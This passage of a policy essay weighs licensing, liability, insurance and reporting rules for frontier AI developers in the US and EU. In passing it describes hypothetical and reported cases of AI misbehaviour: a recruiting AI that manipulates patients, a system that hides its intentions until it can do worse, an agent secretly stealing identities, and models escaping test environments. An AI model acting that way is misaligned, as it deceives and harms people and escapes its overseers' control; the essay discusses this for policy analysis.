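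A threshold can exempt companies that train small models, but the Act's threshold is low, and more of these companies would cross it as chips became cheaper. The charter requirement applies to sellers as well as builders, so it might apply to a small company that only resells another company's system. Anderljung and his coauthors suggested subsidies for small developers, which would reduce the cost of applying but not the advantage of a large company whose lawyers already know the officials.

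A dangerous enough activity may warrant licensing even if licensing reduces competition. Few people object to nuclear regulation because it keeps small businesses from dealing in plutonium. Concern for competition is still a good reason to license as few activities as possible and to set conditions that a competent newcomer could meet.

### If other countries carry on

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that America would keep its lead over China. Opponents of licensing argue more generally that an American rule binds only Americans, so companies could train their models abroad and foreign rivals could overtake those that stayed. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, from early July, called a permanent block unworkable because Chinese models were only months behind and anyone could download most of them.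 Even if America managed to ban them, their makers would still have a vast market in China.

How much this matters depends on the kind of licence. If America is six months ahead, a 30-day review before release delays customers by a month and doesn't slow research. A year-long pause on all advanced development would use up twice that lead. A release licence can also apply to foreign companies that sell to Americans, as it does for medicines. A training licence is hard to enforce once a company moves abroad, though the Act's ban on funding forbidden systems might deter American investors.

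The argument about China assumes that whoever builds the strongest system will control it. If nobody could control it, winning the race would be no advantage. An American developer's accident would also hurt its neighbours regardless of what Chinese developers were doing. The argument is therefore weak against rules for safe testing, but strong against a unilateral ban lasting years.

Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI requires cooperation with China, and compares that cooperation to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill directs the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements, but the pause would start before any were reached. Some people in the industry have told Casar that the pause should start only after there are agreements.

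### Dangers that liberals already license

The liberal argument for requiring a licence is that other remedies can fail. Courts can't compensate victims who are all dead, and fines won't deter someone who expects to win control of the world. If a single mistake could be irreversible, requiring permission beforehand may be the only protection.

Supporters of licensing usually cite nuclear material as a precedent. American law forbids private people to possess plutonium or enriched uranium without a licence, and very few classical liberals object. One misuse could destroy a city, and the licence requirement burdens few people because hardly anyone has an innocent use for plutonium. Inspectors can also weigh and count it. Frontier AI may be as dangerous, but hundreds of millions of people have an innocent use for it, and a thief can copy a model without removing anything an inspector could count.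 The comparison fits a few abilities, such as designing a pathogen, better than it fits a whole model.

Licences for nuclear power stations are a less reassuring precedent. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs, weak demand for electricity and public fear after the Three Mile Island accident explain part of the gap. But power companies burned coal in the meantime, and nuclear regulators had no duty to count the deaths its smoke caused.

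### Fixed criteria or discretion

American gun permits show how much the form of a licence matters. In most states that require a permit to carry a handgun, officials must issue one to any adult who meets stated conditions, such as passing a background check. New York also required applicants to show a special need, which let officials refuse people whose reasons they found unconvincing. The Supreme Court struck down New York's requirement in 2022 but did not object to permits with fixed conditions. Hayek made a similar distinction in discussing dealers in poisons and firearms.

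A training licence with fixed criteria might require a developer to isolate its tests from the internet, protect the model against theft, and have a working way to shut it down. Any company that met these conditions would get the licence, and a judge could overrule a refusal. Under a discretionary licence, officials would decide whether a developer's plans were safe. They could act on a danger that nobody had listed, but they could also reward a friendly company or make an applicant wait until it changed its politics.

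Fixed criteria do better on three of the four tests because they require less knowledge, give officials less power, and leave companies free to do everything that isn't listed. They may do worse at preventing harm, because the worst danger could be one that no legislator foresaw. Congress could allow a short emergency delay to cover that case. American drug law already works in a similar way. A company that wants to begin human trials notifies the FDA and may start after 30 days unless the agency orders it to stop, which it must give reasons for doing. For AI, Congress could add that the order lapses after a few weeks unless a judge confirms it.

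### Who sets the tolerable risk

The Economist argues that elected leaders should decide how much risk the public will tolerate, because that is a political choice, and then leave the testing of models to experts. It objects to politicians bargaining with individual companies, as it thought the Trump administration had done that summer. It also warns against holding back several generations of models, because the few people with access would gain great power and a sudden release would cause chaos.

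This is close to Hayek's idea of a rule announced in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried it in 1986, when it decided that a reactor should add no more than a thousandth to a neighbour's existing risk of dying in an accident. That comes to about one death a year for every two million neighbours. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets the goal because they know how often pumps and valves fail.

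For AI, the approach works best where testers can measure a failure rate, such as how often a safeguard fails to block requests for help with a cyberattack. Politicians could choose an acceptable rate and leave technicians to check whether a model meets it. No comparable records exist for the chance that humans permanently lose control of a system. If politicians set a limit of one in a million, technicians would have to guess whether a model met it, so they would be making the political choice themselves.

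The Economist suggests leaving the technical work to industry bodies, as in finance and electric power, because private companies have more expertise than government. In both industries, such bodies write and enforce detailed rules, but a federal commission must approve the rules first, so the degree of political control depends on how much the commission intervenes.

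## Can lawsuits and insurance replace rules made in advance?

Under a liability system, politicians don't have to decide beforehand how much risk the public will tolerate. A developer trains and sells what it likes, and pays if somebody gets hurt. The Trump administration says it prefers this to new rules. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

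### Why liability appeals to liberals

A court examining an actual injury doesn't have to guess what a model might do. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows its own systems best. It also compensates the victim, which a fine paid to the government doesn't do. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company can lobby one agency more easily than it can influence judges in fifty states.

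Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has worked out a detailed liability scheme for AI. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) argues that liability works even when people disagree about the danger. Legislators who can't settle whether a model is harmless or deadly won't agree on a licence, but they may agree that whoever causes harm should pay for it.

Deterrence still depends on how dangerous the developer believes its AI is. An executive who wrongly thinks there is no danger will spend nothing to avoid paying damages. If an accident happens, the victims may get compensation, but the threat of a lawsuit will not have prevented it.

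### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts, such as car crashes and medical mistakes. In most tort cases, the victim must prove negligence, which means that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and so caused the injury. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply strict liability to a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

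Negligence law may do little to restrain frontier developers. When the driver of a heavy SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the danger to others, or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether the developer used the industry's standard safety methods, not whether anyone should have built the model. A developer that used them would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the methods often fail.

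Judges can set a higher standard than the industry does. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying radios, although most of the industry did not. Radios already existed, but for some dangers from AI, nobody has yet invented a precaution that works.

To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts consider how large the risk is, how much care can reduce it, how common the activity is, and how much it benefits the community. Very few companies train frontier models and the harm could be very large, so training them might qualify. But AI also has great social value, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts hesitate to add new activities to the category.

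Strict liability has support in the classical liberal tradition. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973) that someone who injures another person should normally pay, even if they weren't careless, because otherwise the victim bears the loss from someone else's choice. Rothbard agreed, but he wanted victims to prove the cause of their injury beyond reasonable doubt, which few victims of an AI-assisted attack could do.

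### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Judge Learned Hand stated this rule in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. If a precaution only reduces the probability of harm rather than eliminating it, the precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the expected harm it removes.

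Suppose a developer runs hacking tests with a 1% chance each year of escaping and doing $500 million of damage to other companies. The expected harm is $5 million a year. Isolating the tests would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 0.2%, which saves $4 million on average, so the developer should do it. A second barrier would cost $3 million and cut the chance to 0.1%, which saves only another $500,000 on average, so it isn't worth buying.

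Under either standard, a well-informed court would encourage the developer to buy the first barrier and skip the second. The standards differ over who bears the remaining 0.2%, which causes outsiders an average of $1 million in losses a year. Under negligence, outsiders bear those losses because the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer bears them, so it has a reason to invent a cheaper second barrier and to ask whether the tests are worth running. A court also needs to know less under strict liability, because it doesn't have to judge whether the developer spent enough.

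### When the harm is larger than the company

These calculations assume that the developer can pay. In Ball's Hyperdimensional example, an $800 billion developer is liable for a $5 trillion cyberattack. If the chance of such an attack is 0.1% a year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $800 million a year. It has no financial reason to buy a $2 billion precaution that would remove the danger, even though the precaution costs less than the expected harm.

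Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes. If a developer worth $8 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster with damages greater than its worth, its expected payment is only $8 million a year. So liability deters the poorest companies least, and a rich company has a reason to move its most dangerous work into a small subsidiary. Judges may weaken the incentive further, since they sometimes limit damages that seem unfairly large.

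A developer's executives have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and their own lives. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Weil grants that someone who destroyed the world would die too. But people give their own deaths much less weight than they would give eight billion deaths.

### Charging for a near miss

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophes that could have happened, while someone can still collect. He would first apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI. If a system then caused a harm small enough to compensate, but in a way that revealed a much larger danger, courts would award punitive damages on top of the victim's actual losses.

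His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a risky drug trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. A cleverer system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse. The patients' lawsuit therefore gives a court evidence that the developer risked much more harm than the patients suffered.

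Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* explains how the court would set the sum. The court would estimate how much uninsurable risk the developer created by deploying the system, then ask whether the effort needed to prevent the small accident would also have made the large one less likely. On that basis, the award would be large if a system deceived patients, but not if it merely added up a bill wrongly.

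Weil mentions a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, a deployment with that risk has an expected harm of $1 billion. Out of 10,000 such deployments, on average one would end in catastrophe, causing a $10 trillion loss that nobody could collect. Suppose another 1,000 end in smaller accidents like the drug trial, whose victims can sue. Dividing the $10 trillion among those 1,000 cases would add $10 billion to each award. If the patients lost $50 million, the court would award them $10.05 billion.

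Each developer then faces a 10% chance of a $10 billion award, an average of $1 billion, which equals the expected harm. The size of the award depends on how often small accidents happen compared with catastrophes.

| Smaller accidents for each catastrophe | Punitive award in each case | Who could pay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | An insurer, at the top of the present market |
| 100 | $100 billion | Only a very rich developer |
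| 10 | $1 trillion | Not even Ball's $800 billion developer |

Weil accepts the bottom row as a limit of his scheme. If warnings prove rare, he would consider an approval system like the FDA's as a backstop. The scheme also has trouble with extinction risk. In Weil's example, adding a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would raise the expected harm of each deployment from $1 billion to $81 billion, and the award in each of the 1,000 cases to $810 billion.

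The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 showed that warnings do happen. It did little economic damage, but it revealed that OpenAI had lost control of a system with serious hacking skills, which is the kind of case Weil had in mind. It doesn't show how many such accidents to expect for each catastrophe, and a system that hid its intentions well would cause fewer small accidents than a clumsy one.

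American law limits punitive damages in several ways. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the victim's own loss would be constitutional. The award in the drug-trial example is 200 times the loss. The court said in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. But in 1993 it upheld a $10 million award for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Congress might do better to create a separate charge for the risk, and could direct most of the money to the public so that a few patients did not become billionaires.

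### Compulsory insurance

A company that can't pay ordinary damages can't pay punitive damages either, so Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. A regulator would estimate how much harm a system might do, and the developer would have to buy that much coverage.

An insurer that stands to lose $10 billion has reason to inspect its customer. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing that loss. The insurer must charge at least $10 million a year to cover it. If better isolation cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000, the insurer can charge $2 million, so the developer saves $8 million a year by being careful, without anyone in government having to know how the isolation works.

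Compulsory insurance is still a rule made in advance, because a developer that no insurer will cover may not operate. Classical liberals accept a similar rule for drivers. They may also prefer an insurer to a licensing office. Unlike the drug officials Friedman criticised, an insurer pays when a developer it covers causes an accident and loses premiums when it turns away a safe one. A developer that one insurer refuses can also apply to another.

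The insurance market may be too small to cover the largest AI risks. Weil told Filan that policies top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. His paper had assumed that insurers could cover up to $1 trillion. He would now start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that buys more coverage, treating only risks above the limit as uninsurable.

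Insurers can use the incidents of 2026 to price coverage for ordinary cyberattacks, but the largest losses remain uncertain in Frank Knight's sense, meaning that their probability can't be measured. Insurers could refuse to cover those losses, or charge so much that only the biggest companies could afford a policy.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear companies had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for a reactor, far less than a bad accident could cost, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without more protection. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators bought the private cover, the government promised up to $500 million on top, and nobody owed anything above the total. Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool that the owners of every large reactor must pay into after a serious accident. The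 limit on liability is now roughly $16 billion.

A liability limit is hard to defend on liberal grounds. It makes a nuclear company's electricity cheaper by leaving the reactor's neighbours with the risk of losses above the limit, which they never agreed to bear. For the AI developer in Ball's example, with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster, a $16 billion cap would cut the expected yearly payment from $800 million to $16 million.

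Weil thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if the goal is to compensate victims quickly rather than prevent accidents. Nuclear regulators can accept a weaker financial incentive because engineers know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody has written comparable safety rules for AI, so preventing accidents depends more on developers' fear of paying damages.

The pool is a more attractive idea because reactor owners have reason to watch one another if one owner's accident costs all the others money. Had a similar pool covered AI, Anthropic and Google would have paid for part of the damage at Hugging Face, and would have taken an interest in how OpenAI ran its tests. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with more than ninety reactors, so an AI pool would raise less money after each accident. It would also give its members an excuse to keep out newcomers.

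### Criminals who use the model

If a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, the developer's lawyers will say that the criminal caused the damage. American courts usually accept this defence when the developer could not have foreseen the crime. Developers have published so many warnings about misuse that they would struggle to claim they could not have foreseen it. This creates a bad incentive, because a developer that says less about its model's dangers may be safer in court.

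Courts don't always hold a company liable for misuse it could foresee. Some have protected gun makers, and in 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against them over crimes committed with their guns. Weil argues that AI is different because developers can build in safeguards, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for defending a home but not for murder. This distinction is sound for a chatbot that refuses to help make a poison, but weaker for hacking skills, which both attackers and defenders use.

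Victims may also be unable to prove their case. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Even if they find out, the developer can argue, much as Anthropic did about Fable in June, that the thief could have used another model. When several companies built, adapted and sold the system, most states let the victim collect the full damages from any company found liable and leave the companies to divide the cost.

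These problems mostly disappear when the accident starts in the developer's own laboratory. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment. They thought the company could be liable under ordinary negligence law. The real incidents of 2026 were similar enough to this example that existing law may cover many of them.

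### Juries and design choices

Ball writes that he especially despises the idea of "judges and juries second-guessing" how companies design their algorithms. Jurors would have to decide, years later, whether engineers chose a sensible training method, and knowing that an accident had happened would make almost any choice look careless.

Under strict liability, a jury doesn't have to decide whether the developer's design was sensible, because the developer pays either way. But Weil's proposed punitive damages would require jurors to decide how likely a catastrophe looked to the developer when it deployed the system, which is harder. Each side's experts would offer estimates, and these might differ a thousandfold.

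Weil isn't troubled by inaccurate juries, provided they are right on average, because a developer plans around the average award. This argument fails when awards exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose half of all juries award nothing and half award $20 billion, for an average of $10 billion. If a developer and its insurer can pay only $10 billion between them, they will pay $5 billion on average. Unpredictable juries could therefore deter too little as well as too much.

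### Open models

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer and raise its prices to pay for insurance. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can do none of these things, and it can't recall the model. Strict liability could stop most companies from publishing powerful models, removing what Ball and Howard see as a check on the largest developers.

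Some of that deterrence would be justified, since a dangerous model that nobody can recall puts outsiders at risk. But a developer that gives its model away earns nothing from most of the good the model does, so if it has to pay for the harm, it may hold back a model that would have helped people far more than it hurt them. Weil sees the same problem in safety research, which also helps rival companies, and suggests prizes and subsidies for it.

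Courts usually refuse to apply strict liability to dangerous objects after they leave the maker's control, so a company that publishes a model might face a milder standard than one that keeps its model on its own computers and supervises its use. A legislature that adopts strict liability for AI would have to address this difference to avoid rewarding the less controllable way of releasing a model.

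### Slow courts and missing defendants

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told senators in May 2023 that litigation "can take a decade or more". Senator Hawley, who had suggested letting people sue, asked Marcus whether litigation would really be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. Frontier developers replace their models several times a year, so a court may rule on a system that nobody has used for years.

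Settlements further slow the development of the law. Most defendants pay to end a case before judgment, which helps the victim but leaves other companies without a ruling to follow. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a Florida court allowed a product liability claim to proceed against Character.AI, the developer of a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a boy's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

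Courts are slow, but the threat of a long and expensive lawsuit can change a company's behaviour at once, and van der Merwe and colleagues see that slowness as partly an incentive for safety. The threat works when a company can imagine a victim suing, but it works badly for harms with no clear victim, such as damage to an election, and against developers a court can't reach. A foreign developer may own nothing in the country where its model does harm, and governments that build AI can generally claim immunity.

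In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) criticises people on the technology industry's libertarian right who use their support for liability as an argument against regulation. Aviation, for example, has both liability and regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues also support both, but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. A classical liberal can accept their reasoning for harms where the damages would be too large to collect, and still leave smaller harms to the courts, because adding regulation there would raise costs without improving safety much.

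### American law in late 2026

Congress has passed no general law on who pays when an AI system does harm, so ordinary state tort law applies, with little precedent on general-purpose models. Courts have mostly treated software as a product only when it is part of a physical object. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to get when an AI agent acts by itself. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

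The administration has ruled out protecting the companies. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent refused to let government become a "liability shield" and blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face. But the antitrust relief Amodei had requested that month would not have protected anyone from a lawsuit over an accident.

On October 9 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents at once and repair any harm, or face consequences it did not specify. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland 2026) reports that the warning followed Anthropic's disclosure of a breach. By Hayek's standards this is closer to government discretion than to liability, because a company can't know the penalty beforehand and no injured person brings the claim.

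Members of Congress have proposed several liability laws, which differ in whom they protect and whether the developer must be at fault.

- The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee summary says that it would not tell companies how to develop them. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that it would set back American AI and the economy.
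- Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, it would also cancel contract terms that waive a customer's rights or unreasonably limit liability.
- A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy covers hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would impose both civil and criminal liability. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
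- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue.

Trahan's approach fits the harm principle best, because third parties never agreed to the risk. Blackburn's draft would apply to deals between willing adults, and a classical liberal would ask why an informed business customer may not accept more risk for a lower price. The criminal part of the Hawley–Murphy bill needs more care than the civil part, because the phrase "reasonable limits" is workable for compensating victims but vague when the penalty may be prison.

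Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, tries to close the gap he describes. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The user could not have foreseen the theft, and the victims may be unable to show which precaution the developer missed. Under the bill, the developer would have to compensate the victims if they proved that the same conduct by a person would be a civil wrong, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The bill would leave ordinary negligence law in place for most other accidents.

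None of these proposals had become federal law by the midterm elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills already introduced, like the superintelligence ban, will lapse in January.

Congress could also weaken liability while writing other AI laws. A House draft from June would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would combine a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Nearly all American tort law is state law, so the wording of any override matters a great deal. Weil wants every federal AI statute to include a clause that expressly preserves the right to sue. Without one, judges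 might decide that the federal rules have replaced state tort claims, and victims would lose the remedy that opponents of regulation say they prefer.

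## Is a duty to report computing power and safety practices a light burden?

A person who sues a developer has to prove what happened inside the company, but usually only the company has the records. Insurers pricing the risk and legislators deciding whether to write a rule have the same problem. A reporting duty makes the company record and share some of this information but leaves it free to train and sell what it likes. Many classical liberals who reject licences can accept such a duty, though others think it will lead to licensing.

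### What companies disclose, and why computing power decides who must

Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which require companies to publish information, from reporting requirements, which require them to give it to a government agency. Publication lets academics and independent researchers look for mistakes. Confidential reports can include far more detail, such as how a company protects its model from theft.

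Legislators want disclosure rules to cover the few companies that might build something dangerous and leave out thousands of small software firms. Nobody can measure the danger of a model that doesn't exist yet, so since 2023 most laws have used the amount of computation that goes into training it. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, compares this to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. Developers can estimate the figure beforehand because they have to reserve the chips. The figure was also a fair guide to ability, since the models trained with the most computation were generally the most capable.

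The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If a chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 chips do 10²⁰ a second and reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of full speed the job would take 29 days. That many chips cost billions of dollars, so only a handful of companies could reach the threshold when it first appeared.

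### The rules so far

President Biden's order of October 2023 required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, its protection against theft and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, like the one in the example, also had to report its size and location. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic.

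In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring reports every three months. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details but didn't oppose the idea. Some conservatives objected to using a law about wartime production to collect information on software. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department dropped the proposal.

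The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. A developer above it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model should not be covered, but it bears the burden of proof. This reverses the presumption of liberty, though mainly for duties to test, take precautions and report rather than for permission to operate.

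California began with a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment found that state bills then moved away from liability and towards transparency. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of academics whom Newsom had asked for advice, also recommended transparency in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

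Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report serious incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that the law defines a catastrophe as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

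New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after she and legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the text closer to California's law.

| Rule | Threshold | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden order | 10²⁶ operations | $10,000 or a year in prison | Revoked in January 2025 |
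| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

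Illinois enacted SB 315, a law of the same kind, in 2026. Trump had warned the states against regulating AI (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but Illinois, other states forge*, Associated Press). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

OpenAI has suggested putting the three state laws into a federal statute that would override them, which it calls "reverse federalism" (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). One national standard would spare developers from filing different reports in each state. It would also end the competition between states that a follower of Hayek might value, though the three laws are already similar.

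The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any large developer in California, while the European maximum for a company with $25 billion in revenue is $750 million. The state laws are therefore a light burden, but they also do little to deter a company that wants to hide something.

### The case for reporting

Reporting is the least coercive proposal legislators are considering. A company that tells the government about a dangerous model is still free to release it. The duty resembles Mill's register of poison buyers, except that the company records its own conduct rather than its customers'.

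Reporting also gives officials and the public information they can't get elsewhere. Hayek's argument that a central planner lacks local knowledge is a reason not to let officials decide how a laboratory should work, but they can still be told what it has found. If the Commerce Department had already held test results for every leading model in June 2026, it could have checked Anthropic's argument that weaker models already on sale could find the same software flaws. The department would then have had evidence for its order, or it might never have sent the letter.

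Mandatory disclosure can make a voluntary promise enforceable, much as a law against fraud does. The American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own published plan required. OpenAI disagreed about what the plan meant. A classical liberal can welcome a dispute about the company's own words instead of an official's idea of safety, but a company can protect itself from such disputes by promising less.

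Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", a strategy in which government prepares to regulate but mostly holds off. It would build up the knowledge, staff and legal powers it might need. Like the podcast host Rob Wiblin, they think this can't wait, because secure ways to share information take years to set up. An ill-informed government that suddenly faced an emergency would probably regulate harshly and badly.

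The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They reason that a policy with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worth paying for if it has a 5% chance of making the most important invention in history go better. This reasoning is the weakest part of their argument, since it would justify nearly any programme that somebody linked to AI, and taxpayers have no choice about paying. The case for requiring a few companies to file a few reports doesn't depend on it.

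They also want to protect employees who report dangers. SB 53 does this, but only for staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risk. Other laws usually protect only people who report lawbreaking. Releasing a model like Mythos without warning would probably have been legal, so an engineer who told the government about such a plan might have had no protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of serious dangers even where nobody has broken a law. The bill would restrict a company's freedom to dismiss people, which strict libertarians usually defend, but would require almost nothing else from the company.

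### Forced speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The Supreme Court has allowed states to require advertisements to include plain, uncontroversial facts. The number of operations used to train a model is such a fact, but a company's opinion about whether its model could help kill people is more open to dispute.

In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against two California laws on First Amendment grounds. One required social media companies to explain how they deal with hate speech and extremism, and the other required online services to assess whether they might expose children to harmful material. A developer could raise the same objection to SB 53. The state could answer that a model's ability to design a virus is a safety hazard, like a chemical leak, rather than a contested moral question. The objection would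 have more force against a law that required companies to give their views on bias or misinformation.

Trade secrets are property, and classical liberals expect government to protect property. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property in 1984, when a pesticide company objected that regulators could disclose the test data it had to submit. The court held that the government might owe compensation if it had promised to keep the data secret and then revealed it. SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

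Even confidential reports create a security risk, because a file on how five companies protect their models would be valuable to a foreign spy. Winter and Bullock think most state governments couldn't handle such information securely, so they would leave detailed reporting to the federal government.

### Watching who uses computers

A threshold based on computing power requires someone to count operations. Developers can count their own, but a government that doubts them may turn to the companies that rent out chips. Biden's order took a first step toward this by telling the Commerce Department to propose requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models.

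American banking shows how such a duty can spread. In 1972 the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, which would be more than $75,000 today. Officials left the figure unchanged for half a century, and banks eventually filed about 20 million reports a year, mostly about people who had done nothing wrong. The falling price of computing could have the same effect as inflation if the reporting threshold is fixed, so a duty that covers a few giant companies today could later cover universities and hobbyists without any legislator voting to include them.

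Montana passed a law against this kind of drift in April 2025. Its Right to Compute Act treats the private use of computers as part of the rights to property and free expression. State and local governments may restrict lawful use only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The interests the Act recognises include risk plans for critical infrastructure that AI controls. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, has offered other states a similar text.

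The Montana standard makes it a legal obligation to look for a less coercive means. A rule requiring a safety report from a company with $500 million in revenue would probably pass, because it stops nobody from using a computer. Requiring cloud companies to report every customer who rents many chips would be harder to defend, and a pause on all training above a fixed threshold would be harder still, since it would apply whether or not a model was dangerous.

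The Act gives frontier developers little protection in practice. It doesn't bind Congress or other states, and a later Montana legislature can repeal it. Because it protects only lawful purposes, legislators could also try to get around it by making a purpose unlawful.

### A first step towards licensing?

Libertarians suspect that reporting will lead to stricter control, and some supporters of reporting think it should. Winter and Bullock say that auditing is the next step once good reporting rules exist, and that better-informed officials would design any later regulation better. Stan reports that the negotiators of a Senate draft from September 2026 want to go further and give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

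The state laws give less support to this fear. SB 1047 would have created new liability, but its successor mostly requires disclosure. New York started with a ban on unsafe releases but dropped it. As the June letter to Anthropic showed, officials can impose a licence without any reporting law.

Which agency receives the reports deserves more attention than it gets. Under the 2024 proposal, they would have gone to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which also sent the letter of June 12. A developer that tells the bureau about a dangerous ability may be giving it grounds for another letter. The voluntary federal review has the same flaw.

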